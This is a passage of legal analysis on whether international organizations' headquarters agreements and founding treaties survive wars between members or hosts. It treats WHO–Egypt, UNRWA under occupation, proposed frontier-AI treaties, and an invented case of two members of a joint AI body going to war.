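The security clause in the WHO's headquarters agreement is about as close to a war clause as an ordinary headquarters agreement comes. It lets the host state act before consulting the WHO, which is realistic. It does not define "precautions", and a nervous government could interpret the word very broadly. But the duty to agree on measures to protect the WHO makes sense only if the organization stays in the country, so the clause is a bad basis for expelling it. By the logic of the 2011 articles, an agreement's own rule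 on security also takes precedence over a vaguer claim that war suspends the whole agreement.

A host that can end the headquarters agreement on two years' notice doesn't need the war as a legal ground for doing so, though the war gives it an argument for ending the agreement sooner. Organizations can use notice clauses too. In November 1991 the European Community suspended its trade concessions to Yugoslavia, and two weeks later it ended the cooperation agreement under that agreement's ordinary six-month notice clause.

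### The duty to talk before a move

When a headquarters agreement does not settle how the host and the organization may part, the main authority is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of December 1980 on the WHO and Egypt. The WHO's eastern Mediterranean office was in Alexandria. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, Arab governments in the region wanted to move the office to Amman, Jordan. The WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt had the same clause as the Swiss agreement, providing for a year of talks and two years' notice. Members disagreed about whether the clause applied to moving an office or only to revising the office's privileges, so the WHO's assembly asked the Court.

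The Court thought the question too narrow. Whatever the clause meant, the WHO and Egypt had built up a legal relationship over three decades, and it carried duties of cooperation and good faith on both sides. From this the Court derived three obligations:

1. The WHO and Egypt had to consult each other about whether and how a move could take place.
2. If the WHO decided to move, they had to negotiate the practical arrangements, so as to do as little harm as possible to the organization's work and to Egypt's interests.
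3. Whichever of them wanted the move had to give the other reasonable notice.

The Court did not set a notice period, but it pointed to the periods in other host agreements and to the twelve-month minimum in the law of treaties. The office ultimately stayed in Egypt.

The opinion did not involve armed conflict, so it is indirect evidence about war, but its reasoning doesn't depend on peace. A host and an organization that have worked together for years have at least as much interest in an orderly separation during war as in peacetime, and probably more. War does change how much time counts as reasonable. In the summer of 1940, with Switzerland surrounded by Germany and its allies, the International Labour Organization moved its working centre from Geneva to Montreal within a few months, and asking it to wait two years would have been unreasonable.

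The obligations bind the organization as well as the host. An organization that leaves without notice, with its debts unpaid and its staff out of work, may be in breach.

### The host fights another member

A host state at war with a fellow member has to decide whether to let the enemy's delegates in. The United States has generally admitted them to New York. On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's ambassador spoke at an emergency meeting of the Security Council the same day. Iraq kept its mission in the city during the wars of 1991 and 2003.

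This is decent evidence that the agreement continues to operate, because the United States was doing what the agreement requires when it had strong reasons not to. But the UN is an unusual case, because the United States benefits a great deal from hosting it and would suffer serious political damage if it shut out a belligerent. The United States has also confined some hostile governments' diplomats to small areas of New York, and the agreement's promise of access to the headquarters does not clearly prohibit this.

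A technical organization is a harder case because its members send people to work there as well as to attend meetings. Suppose the four-state satellite centre has its main control room in one of the two members at war. A headquarters agreement on the usual model would oblige the host to admit the centre's staff, whatever their nationality. The host will argue, with some justification, that an enemy engineer controlling an imaging satellite endangers its troops. With a Swiss-type clause, it could bar the engineer from the control room immediately and then agree on a substitute with the centre, perhaps a colleague from one of the members at peace. Without such a clause, it would have to justify the exclusion as self-defence, by analogy with the 2011 articles.

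The host state cannot use the headquarters agreement to take away an enemy's membership or vote, which depend on the founding treaty. But it may be able to exclude the enemy in practice by refusing visas to its delegates, who then cannot attend council meetings at headquarters. If their rules allow it, the other members could respond by meeting elsewhere, as the General Assembly did in Geneva in 1988. Moving the meeting would not help if the members need fixed facilities at headquarters, such as a control room.

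### A non-member attacks the host

If the attacker is not a member of the organization, no two members are at war with each other, so the host has no enemy delegates to exclude. The legal problem is mostly about what the host can still provide to the organization and what it would like to take from it.

The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine has continued to run projects since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and the United States agreed in 1993 to set it up in Kyiv, mainly to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. Russia is not a member. The centre largely funds research, which is less vulnerable to power cuts and air raids than a large machine would be, and its foreign members support Ukraine. Other organizations whose host state is at war might not be able to continue.

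A host under attack may want to turn the organization's building into a hospital, give its vehicles to the army and conscript its younger employees. The General Convention protects UN property from requisition wherever it is and exempts UN officials from national service. That exemption can be hard on a country fighting for its existence, and not every organization secures it for staff who are citizens of the host. A host that cannot keep the electricity on may plead impossibility of performance, but wanting the organization's generators for its own use does not qualify.

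### The seat under occupation

When a host state is occupied, the government that made the headquarters agreement remains the party to it, because occupation does not transfer sovereignty. But that government can no longer carry out the agreement, because the occupying army controls the building. The occupier is able to carry out the agreement, although it never signed it.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era predecessor of the International Court of Justice, had its seat at The Hague when Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. That summer its president and registrar moved to Geneva, while one judge stayed behind with a few Dutch officials. The Court heard no more cases, so the legal position of its headquarters hardly mattered.

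An occupier's duties depend heavily on whether it is a member of the organization. The law of occupation requires a non-member to respect the local laws in force unless absolutely prevented, and those laws may include the statute that gives the organization its immunities. A member has duties of its own, which the International Court of Justice set out in October 2025.

Israel took the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip in the war of June 1967. On 14 June, days after the fighting stopped, Israel and UNRWA agreed in an exchange of letters that the agency would continue its work there with Israel's full cooperation. Israel promised to protect the agency's staff and property, let its vehicles and international employees move freely, provide radio, telecommunications and landing facilities, and supply some warehousing and transport free of charge. It also recognized that the General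 Convention governed its relations with the agency.

The 1967 agreement lasted 57 years and through several wars. On 28 October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws to end UNRWA's operations and Israel's cooperation with it. Israel alleged, among other things, that UNRWA employees had taken part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. In early November it told the UN that it was ending the agreement. The 1967 letters that formed the agreement set no notice period, so under their terms this may have been enough to end it, leaving aside the general duties the International Court of Justice set out in 1980.

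In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had towards the UN and others working in the occupied territory. On immunities, the Court said in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) that the General Convention, and the article of the UN Charter behind it, "do not cease to operate in the context of armed conflict". It found this consistent with the purposes of an organization that often works in areas of tension and conflict. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion issued on the obligations of Israel*, ten of the eleven judges agreed that Israel must respect the immunities of the UN and its officials.

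An occupying power has to respect the UN's immunities wherever it exercises jurisdiction and control, so Israel can be bound by them in Gaza even though Gaza is not Israeli territory. The Charter grants the immunities in "the territory of each of its Members", but the Court read those words as describing where states ordinarily have jurisdiction, not as a limit. UNRWA's schools and clinics count as UN premises if their services belong to its mandate. UN property is also immune from interference by legislation, so a Knesset law does not remove that protection.

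The Court then applied the duty to consult during an armed conflict. It said that cooperation requires Israel to pursue consultation and negotiation when a difference arises with the UN, and it cited its 1980 opinion on the WHO and Egypt in support. That makes the earlier opinion much more useful to an organization whose host is at war.

The ruling reaffirmed the Court's 1980 holding that states have a sovereign power to decide whether to accept an organization's headquarters or regional office in their territory. The UN's presence inside Israel therefore depends on Israel's consent. Israel is not entitled to decide alone in the occupied territory, because it has no sovereignty there. As a result, an organization has a stronger claim to stay against an occupier than against the lawful host that invited it.

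The opinion is advisory, and Israel's foreign ministry rejected it. Although the immunities were in force throughout the conflict, UNRWA had by then lost its East Jerusalem office, and its international staff could not enter the territory. The Court cited UNRWA's early September 2025 count of 312 installations affected by the conflict and more than 360 team members killed since October 2023. About 12,000 locally recruited staff were still working in Gaza.

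### Why the immunities convention outlasts the agreement

Israel still owes UNRWA immunity after ending the 1967 agreement, because the immunity comes from other sources. According to the United Nations text, these are Israel's membership of the UN and its accession to the General Convention, without reservation, in September 1949. The letters that made up the 1967 agreement only acknowledged that the convention applied.

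The General Convention is also much harder to leave. It binds each of its 162 parties for as long as that state remains a member of the UN, unless the state joins a revised version. It has no separate withdrawal clause, so a government that wanted to end the immunities would have to leave the UN, and the Charter does not provide for that either. If the UN and a member disagree about the convention, the UN can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both must accept as decisive. The General Assembly's 2024 question to the Court was much broader than a disagreement of that kind.

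The multilateral convention protects an organization's property and people wherever they are, but it does not give the organization a right to a site or oblige the host to supply landing facilities, free warehouses and passes for drivers. Those were the practical parts of the 1967 agreement, and UNRWA needed them every working day. The New York headquarters agreement is explicitly to be read as complementary to the General Convention, and neither narrows the other unless they flatly conflict.

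An organization outside the UN system cannot rely on the General Convention, so its founders have to write any protection beyond the headquarters agreement into the founding treaty. If the satellite centre's founding treaty declares its premises and archives inviolable, a host that cancels the headquarters agreement still owes the other three members, including the two at peace, a duty to respect that inviolability. If the treaty leaves all immunities to the headquarters agreement, they depend on a single bilateral agreement with a government at war.

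## What proposed AI treaties say about exit and war

Governments have not yet concluded a treaty to cap frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day, or to build it jointly. The nearest texts are drafts and proposals by researchers. Some describe chips, votes and inspections in great detail, but their provisions on membership, disputes and withdrawal do not cover a war between members that starts over something other than AI.

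### Restraining AI and building it together

A *restraint agreement* commits each state not to train AI systems above some limit, while a *joint development* agreement has states build the systems together through a joint AI body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the two as separate institutions: a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips, and a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would develop AI.

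A state can obey a limit on AI training without its enemy's cooperation. But in war it loses the assurance that the enemy is obeying too, just when both have the strongest military reasons to want the systems they promised not to build. A joint laboratory, by contrast, depends on the enemy's cooperation for its daily work, and it owns things that the members may fight over.

Several proposals combine a joint AI project with restrictions on AI development elsewhere. *Taking control* (2023) describes a consortium that would be the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and would also stop others from developing advanced AI illegally. If war shut one member out of the laboratory, that member would ask why it should still observe the ban. The other members would struggle to argue that the ban is separable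 from the rest of the treaty, since the member may well have accepted the ban to gain access to the laboratory.

### The draft agreement against superintelligence

One of the most detailed proposed treaties to restrict AI development is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in California. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval for runs above 10^22.

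The draft would also create an organization, so it is partly a founding treaty. The organization's Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and monitors training.

Under article XV, the agreement has no end date. A party may leave under the usual supreme-interests clause, but it must give twelve months' notice, four times the period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During those months it must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. It must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable.

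A state that leaves this treaty would have less freedom of action than it had as a member, whereas leaving a treaty normally restores that freedom. Scher and colleagues intend this because they fear that one country's departure could restart the race for everybody. They also mention stronger barriers they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters.

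These exit terms would be nearly unusable for a state at war. If the United States gave notice during a war with China, it would have to destroy its chips or send them to a place China had approved, and Chinese officials would be entitled to oversee the work. A government in that position would more likely claim to suspend the agreement, as Ukraine did with the mine convention. Article XV does not mention suspension, so states would again argue over whether a party that cannot readily withdraw may suspend. Those objecting would have a weaker textual case than they had against Ukraine because article XV, unlike the mine convention, does not delay a withdrawal until an armed conflict ends.

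Suppose the war is over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, and neither government tries to leave. The ban would survive a deadlock in the Council, because proposed changes fail without consensus and the existing limits continue. But much of the machinery would stop:

- The Council could not adopt a budget or appoint the technical body's head.
- It could not order an inspection of a suspected site, which also requires consensus.
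- Permitted training runs above the lower threshold could not start, since American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve them in writing.

Each side could still watch the other with satellites and spies, as the draft encourages, but that would probably not be enough to keep either from cheating. It is much easier to find a data centre by satellite than to work out what its chips are computing.

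The draft also lacks an independent judge. Under article XI, a party that suspects a violation must first ask the other party for an explanation, due within five days, and can then turn to the Executive Council. The Council's only members are the two most likely adversaries, whereas the aviation council had members besides India and Pakistan. Article XI does not exclude a party to the dispute from the decision.

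### Could a Protective Action start a war?

Article XII authorizes *Protective Actions*, measures to stop a state or anyone else from building superintelligence in breach of the limits. They include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware and its supporting facilities. A party may use them against another party or an outsider. It needs "credible evidence" that the target is pursuing superintelligence or is about to, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try sanctions and similar pressure.

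A party can act without the Council's permission, because the Council reviews the action only afterwards. The trigger for action is also broad, because the draft counts unauthorized AI development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A state could therefore become a lawful target under the draft by exceeding a training limit, and Scher and colleagues say that their numbers for these limits are guesses that need further study.

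The draft's rules are meant to keep such an action from becoming a war. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties agree that an action meeting the requirements is "not construed as an act of aggression or justification for the use of force", and they promise not to retaliate.

The International Law Commission's 2011 articles define an armed conflict between states by the resort to armed force, so an air strike on a data centre would meet the definition whatever the two governments had agreed to call it. A cyber operation that only corrupted a training run might not. An air strike would therefore raise the question of what happens to every other treaty between the two states, including the founding treaties of organizations that have nothing to do with AI.

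The promise not to retaliate is also fragile. It covers only actions that meet the requirements, and the target will say that the evidence was false or the strike excessive, and then claim self-defence. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can presumably block an adverse finding in the Executive Council, and it can veto one in the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent for their draft, but Iran responded to both with missiles.

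The UN Charter sets a further limit, since it prevails over other treaties and prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The draft asserts that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence, but the Charter's article on self-defence refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many governments reject a wider reading. Supporters could reply that by joining the agreement, a state consents in advance to being struck, but this argument is weak if the state objects at the time of the strike.

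It is even weaker against a state that has left. Article XV provides that a former party "remains subject to Protective Actions", yet the same sentence calls it a non-party. Such a state has given up its rights under the agreement, and its promise not to retaliate has presumably ended too. The remaining parties would need a justification from outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues point to the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, some years after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, so they are a poor precedent for a strike that one government decides on alone.

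So a Protective Action could well begin an armed conflict, between parties or with a former party. Under Article XII, the action is expected to stop once the target complies, and the target is not expelled. This is good evidence that the drafters meant the agreement to continue through limited fighting over AI itself, but much weaker evidence of what they intended for a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

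### Exit when an outsider catches up

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when a limit on AI training should be relaxed or ended. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that some weaker AI powers have not, and that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips. None of the treaties he surveys, including the Washington Naval Treaty and several on nuclear weapons, sets criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave before then.

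He judges possible exit conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. *Accuracy*: the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. *Sovereignty*: a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
3. *Verifiability*: everybody can tell whether the condition is met.
4. *Precedent*: earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

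A right to leave because of extraordinary events does well on sovereignty but badly on accuracy and verifiability. Finke includes one anyway because a non-signatory that was far behind could buy enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. The signatories would then need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. He would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

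Finke also thinks that article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances, would likely apply if a non-signatory had a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. This argument would probably fail under the agreement he recommends. Its notice period is set to match that very change, so the parties could hardly claim they had not foreseen it. The change also would not radically transform their obligations, because a training limit requires the same restraint after an outsider catches up as before, even if obeying it is more dangerous. Ukraine's argument about an enemy outside the mine convention faced a similar difficulty.

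The argument is more likely to succeed if the treaty has no withdrawal clause and its negotiating record shows that everybody expected the outsiders to join. Even then, a signatory would have to show that the outsiders' absence from the race was an essential basis of its consent.

Finke's recommendations do not address a war between signatories, but such a war could cause his agreement to lapse. The agreement ends after five years. In that time a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the limit, and if the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years. An enemy that refuses both can therefore let the agreement expire, whereas under the superintelligence draft, refusing to agree keeps the ban in force.

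In Finke's scenario, states comply mainly to protect their reputations, which he considers most valuable while states continue to gain from trade. Two belligerents have usually stopped trading with each other, so they would have less to lose by cheating, though they might still care what neutral states think. His appendix notes that a state cannot complete its withdrawal from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons while it is party to an armed conflict, but he does not apply that rule to AI. A belligerent could leave his agreement four months after giving notice, which would help a state under attack but worry other states.

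Scher and colleagues suggest that the world might lift its restrictions once it meets several conditions, one of which is having a globally monitored AI project. Finke worries that states would be reluctant to create an organization that might rival them in power. He adds that if that condition named a particular state as a necessary member, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. A war between two necessary members could also keep the restrictions in force, without either of them intending it.

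### Two proposals for joint development

The proposals for a shared project contain much less legal detail. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a company-like organization called Intelsat for AGI, after the body that Western states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The paper includes a draft treaty in plain English.

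| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | All states, perhaps led by the United States and China | Nine founding states; other states and large companies may join later |
| Who decides? | No rule | States vote by equity; the United States holds 52 percent |
| Where is it? | In a neutral country, such as Singapore | No seat; half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding states |
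| How does a member leave? | No rule | No rule |
| Who keeps the models, chips and data when a member leaves? | No rule | The organization owns the models; no rule on chips or data |
| What happens in a war between members? | No rule | No rule |

Hausenloy and colleagues wrote a short vision of the institution and left aside its political feasibility and detailed rules, so the gaps are understandable. Their choice of a neutral seat would help in a war, since the host would probably not be a belligerent. But they also want the facility to be among the most secure on earth, with isolated networks, strict background checks and prison sentences for leaks. Such an organization would struggle to keep employing citizens of two enemy states. They suggest that many states could join the ban on outside development and far fewer could join the most sensitive research. If so, a war might interrupt the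 research for only a few members.

The paper compares MAGIC with CERN and ITER, which also concentrate equipment that no single member has. But leaving MAGIC would differ from leaving CERN. A member that leaves CERN loses little knowledge, because CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires the organization to publish its results or make them generally available. MAGIC's results would be secret, at least until somebody had checked them for danger. A departing state would want to know whether it could keep what its scientists had learned, and the proposed non-compete clauses would bar those scientists from similar work elsewhere. The paper does not settle whether the state itself would still have to observe the ban.

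Forethought models its proposed voting rules on Intelsat's early years. According to its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60 percent of Intelsat's votes, but important decisions required another 12.5 percent, so it needed some European votes. The United States promised to renegotiate in return for a quick agreement, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40 percent.

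In the AI version, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would share 15 percent. Ten percent would be reserved for countries that respect the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to later members. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

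Major decisions, including enforcement and treaty amendments, need two thirds of the votes. The proposal's summary also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Companies have no vote, and if unsold shares have none either, the United States would start with 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent. Without the founding members' condition, it could then amend the treaty by itself, even during a war with another member.

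The nine founders are close partners, so a war among them is hard to imagine, but the draft also invites China and, under the name Chinese Taipei, Taiwan to join. The closest thing it has to a war clause is a promise not to use the organization's AI to violate the sovereignty of members or of outsiders that respect the rules. Outsiders lose their benefits if they attack a member, but the draft has no matching penalty for a member that attacks another. Members can vote to refuse an applicant, but the draft gives them no express power to expel a member.

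The 2026 proposal lacks exit rules, but two technical measures would partly make up for this. The organization would encrypt the finished model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, and distribute parts to the founding members. Six of the nine founders, or two thirds, would be needed to decrypt them. Leaders of all the founding states would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought designed both measures mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also work in a war. A founder that left with its part of the weights could not run the model alone, while six of the others still could.

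A host country that left would still have the data centre on its soil, with thousands of valuable chips in it. The other members could presumably switch the chips off but not get them back, and the draft does not settle who owns them. The draft also has no provisions for the off switches or the divided weights, which appear only in the accompanying proposal. No clause would therefore allow a government to shut down an enemy's data centre, and the enemy could call the shutdown a breach.

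## A worked case: two members of a joint AI body go to war

In this invented case, six states have created a joint AI body whose offices and only large computing site are in H, the host state. Each member pays a fixed percentage of the budget and has the same number of votes.

| Member | Votes, and percentage of the budget | Position once A attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Attacker, with a veto in the UN Security Council |
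| B | 25 | Attacked state |
| C | 15 | Third state |
| D | 12 | Third state |
| E | 10 | Third state |
| H | 8 | Third state and host |

The founding treaty creates a council and a secretariat. It gives the body the exclusive right to develop frontier AI, so the members may not do so on their own. In return, every member may use the models the body trains. Every member must also pay its share. The council needs four of the six members present to meet and 60 of the 100 votes to make a decision. The treaty has no clause on war, suspension or expulsion.

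A then invades B. B wants A cut off from the body's models and wants to be free to build models of its own. Lawyers on both sides will argue from the 2011 articles.

### From article 3 to the annex

Under article 3, the invasion does not by itself end or suspend the treaty. When the war begins, A still owes its 30 per cent, B still may not develop frontier AI, and both still have their seats. Article 4 doesn't apply, because the treaty has no war clause.

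Under Article 5, the lawyers have to interpret the treaty's text. For the ban on national development, they can borrow a question from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which the International Law Commission quotes. The Court asked whether states had intended their duties under environmental treaties to be "obligations of total restraint during military conflict", and it did not think they could have meant to give up self-defence. If the AI treaty's preamble describes uncontrolled frontier AI as a danger to humanity, C can argue that the members did intend total restraint, because war does not reduce that danger. If the preamble is about sharing costs, B can more easily argue that they did not.

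If the treaty's text does not settle the question, the article 6 factors give different results for different parts of the treaty. Four of the six members are at peace, which favours continuity, although the two at war supply 55 per cent of the money. The full-scale invasion and the fact that both armies can use the models weigh heavily against continued sharing between A and B, but only slightly against a seat on the council, because a seat does not strengthen any member's army.

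Article 7 and the annex add the presumption that founding treaties continue to operate, which is strongest for the clauses that create organs. So the council and the secretariat survive without much difficulty. It is harder to say whether the other three parts of the treaty do.

### What separability can do for B

B wants to suspend the clauses that hurt it and keep the rest. To do that, it must first pass the separability test in article 11, which protects terms that the other parties' consent depended on.

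Some duties can easily be suspended. Suppose the treaty also obliges members to admit one another's engineers for training. B can stop admitting A's engineers, because nobody joined the body because of that clause and the council can function without it.

The ban and the right to use the models are much harder to suspend separately, because each government gave up its own frontier programme in return for access to the shared one. Forethought argues that most of the gains from an international project depend on a monopoly on developing AGI and a check on the leading country's power, so members could plausibly call the ban essential. If B suspended the ban but kept its access, C, D, E and H could also complain of a significant imbalance, because B would have both the shared models and its own while they still observed the ban. On this route B would have to suspend the whole treaty, and would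 lose access to the models it needs and to the council in which it has friends.

Self-defence gives B a better route. Article 14 lets an attacked state suspend a treaty "in whole or in part", insofar as the treaty's operation is incompatible with the state's defence. The Commission does not explain whether the three conditions of article 11 also apply here. They probably do not. If they did, an attacked state would often have to suspend an entire treaty to escape one dangerous clause, which is hard to reconcile with the words "insofar as".

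### How far self-defence takes B

B has a very strong claim to suspend sharing with A. No plausible reading of self-defence requires a state to improve the software of an army that is invading it. The suspension is also narrow, since it leaves B's relations with the other four members unchanged.

But B can suspend only its own duties. It can withhold the data, research and engineers that it supplies to the body, to the extent that the results would reach A. It cannot order the secretariat in H to close A's account, which takes a council decision or action by H.

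The third states have a reason of their own to limit access. The traditional law of neutrality forbids a neutral government to supply either belligerent with war material, and that duty prevails over the 2011 articles. It is unsettled whether a frontier model counts as war material, but one that finds weaknesses in military networks comes fairly close. Strict neutrality would cut off B as well as its attacker, so B will have to persuade C, D, E and H that they may help the victim of an attack, as many governments now believe.

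B's argument best fits the purpose of article 14 when applied to the ban. According to the Commission, the article prevents an aggressor that has ignored the prohibition on force from disarming its victim by demanding "the strict application of the existing law". A would be doing this if it invaded B and then held B to its promise not to build the systems that might stop the invasion.

Ukraine has argued along these lines about the convention banning anti-personnel mines. LB.ua's *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобовязань України за Оттавською конвенцією* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman defended the suspension again in April 2026. He cited the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and said that the point was to protect Ukraine's people now, whatever Russia did. B is in a stronger legal position than Ukraine, because nothing in the invented treaty suggests that its drafters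 meant it to apply in war.

B still has to show that the ban is incompatible with its defence, which is difficult because data centres take months to build. The record for a frontier data centre is four months, and Finke puts the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt site at twelve, so a national programme started on the day of the invasion would contribute nothing to a three-week war. Unless B already has enough chips to begin training at once, its claim becomes more convincing the longer the war lasts.

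The larger difficulty is that B cannot suspend the ban towards A alone, because if B trains a frontier model, C, D, E and H are affected too. Article 14 may allow this, but C could still object that this particular defence endangers everybody, even if it accepts that B may defend itself.

### Why nobody may ever rule on A's notice

A will probably send a notice as well. It will claim that B struck first, or was about to, and announce that it is suspending the ban so that it can develop its own frontier AI. Article 15 bars an aggressor from doing this if the aggressor would benefit, and A obviously would.

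The bar depends on a Security Council finding of aggression, which A can veto. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which in March 2022 deplored Russia's aggression against Ukraine by 141 votes to five. But such a resolution is a recommendation, and the Commission's commentary on article 15 gives the Assembly no part in the procedure. A tribunal that could hear disputes under the founding treaty might treat an Assembly vote as evidence of aggression, but the invented treaty has no such tribunal, and A is unlikely to agree to one after the invasion.

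B's notice is also open to challenge. A victim that relies on self-defence must still follow the rules on notification, objection and peaceful settlement, since article 14 does not displace them. If A or C objects to B's notice, and B and C object to A's, both notices stay in dispute until the states concerned settle the matter. Even a dispute over a single notice can take a long time to settle. The dispute over Ukraine's suspension of the mine convention was still open in December 2026, more than sixteen months after Ukraine gave notice, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

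Meanwhile, A and B are both free in practice to start building. The third states have fewer legal options than A or B. The International Law Commission expects that parties at peace may be unable to justify suspending a treaty because of someone else's war. In that case they could only seek an amendment, which A could block if amendments need every member's consent.

The ordinary law of treaties does give them a way out. Once A trains a frontier model in breach of the ban, C can argue that the breach radically changes the position of every other party, as a breach of a disarmament treaty does, and suspend the ban for itself. D, E and H can do the same. The ban could thus lapse as each party gives notice, while the founding treaty remained in force. The joint body's own work would also change, because the body in H would be competing with two of its own members. *Taking control* relies on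 a worldwide cap on computing to let its proposed consortium do safety research "without getting locked into a dangerous race".

### The votes and the money

The four third states can hold a valid meeting without A and B, because four out of six is exactly two thirds. Together they have 15 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 45 votes, 15 short of the 60 they need to make a decision. The council therefore cannot decide anything if both belligerents stay away or vote against every proposal.

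B has good reason to attend, however. With B's 25 votes the third states have 70, and A cannot stop them alone, since blocking a decision takes more than 40 votes and A has 30. They could pass a budget and, if the treaty puts access to the models under the council's control, cut A off. They could do this without E or H, which would leave 60 or 62 votes, but not without C or D. So A's best strategy is to persuade D, perhaps by threatening its trade, that voting with B would mean taking sides in the war. D would only have to abstain for the motion to fail.

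Leaving the belligerents' votes out of the count would remove this problem. The threshold would become 60 per cent of 45, or 27 votes. C and D together hold exactly 27, so two states could commit the six-member body, provided E and H attended. If either were absent, there would be no quorum, unless the rule also left A and B out of the quorum count.

The council probably could not adopt such a rule after the war had begun, because no clause allows it to take away a member's vote. The rule would also punish the victim, because A could take 25 votes from B by attacking it.

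If A and B both stop paying, the budget falls by 55 per cent. To restore it, each third state would have to pay about 2.2 times its normal share. C's share would rise from 15 to 33 per cent of the original budget, and H's from 8 to nearly 18 per cent. The third states may be unwilling to pay that much for a project that has lost its two largest members.

Neither belligerent has a very good legal reason to stop paying its contributions. Both can still transfer money to H, which is at peace. B can object to paying for models that A's army uses, but that objection is much weaker once the council has cut A off. A might cite the ruling on Ethiopia's pension payments, but those went to the enemy's side, whereas A's contribution goes to an organization in a third state. A could reply that the organization now works for B, which is not absurd if the council has voted to serve B and exclude A.

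### If A attacks the host instead

If A instead attacks H and B remains at peace, the body is in a better position on paper. The belligerents now hold 38 votes, and the third states, B, C, D and E, hold 62. The third states can reach 60 only if all four agree, since losing even E would leave them with 52. The budget falls by at most 38 per cent.

If a wartime rule excludes A and H, the threshold is 60 per cent of 62, or 37.2 votes. B and C together exceed it with 40 votes. C, D and E together have 37 and fall just short, so the rule gives B a veto it did not have in peacetime. Drafters of such a rule should work through every possible pair of enemies, because the results differ so much from pair to pair.

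These favourable numbers do not reflect the computing site's location in a war zone. If the 2011 articles apply by analogy to the headquarters agreement, the agreement does not lapse, and H must give notice to suspend any part of it.

The council can meet away from its seat, in C or by video, if its rules allow, and H has no strong reason to object. Moving the seat permanently would require the talks and reasonable notice set out in the 1980 opinion on the WHO and Egypt, though reasonable notice may be only a few days while missiles are landing nearby.

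H will want to remove the body's employees who are citizens of A, and may want to question them. If they have the usual immunities, H can't arrest them for what they did in their work. It can ask the body to send them elsewhere, and the body would be wise to agree. H's own citizens on the staff may face conscription unless the agreement exempts them.

H will be tempted to use the joint body's computing site for its own defence. The body's property is probably immune from requisition, and the body also has a practical reason to refuse, because military use would make the site more likely to become a lawful target. Under the law of armed conflict, A may attack an object that makes an effective contribution to its enemy's military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre used to plan H's air defence would meet that test far more easily than one used to train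 models for six states. Inviolability mainly protects the site from searches and seizures, so the body cannot rely on it to prevent an attack.

If A's army captures the site, A is still a member, so any immunity in the founding treaty binds it there, at least if the reasoning of the Court's 2025 opinion on Israel and the UN extends to a smaller organization. If the immunities appear only in the headquarters agreement, A will argue that it never signed that agreement. Either way, A could be made to return the chips after the war, but it could also have copied the models in the first week, and no court order could undo that.

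### Six drafting choices

The founders could have dealt with much of this in advance. Each of the following clauses would help, and each has a price.

| Choice | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity clause | Organs, property, immunities and debts | If it covers everything, B must go on helping its attacker |
| Limited suspension by notice | The rest of the treaty when one duty becomes intolerable | The attacker can use it too |
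| Wartime voting rules | The council's ability to pass a budget | The victim may lose its vote, and the balance among the others shifts |
| Custody of models by third states | Control of the models if a belligerent leaves or captures the site | Slower use, and pressure on the custodians |
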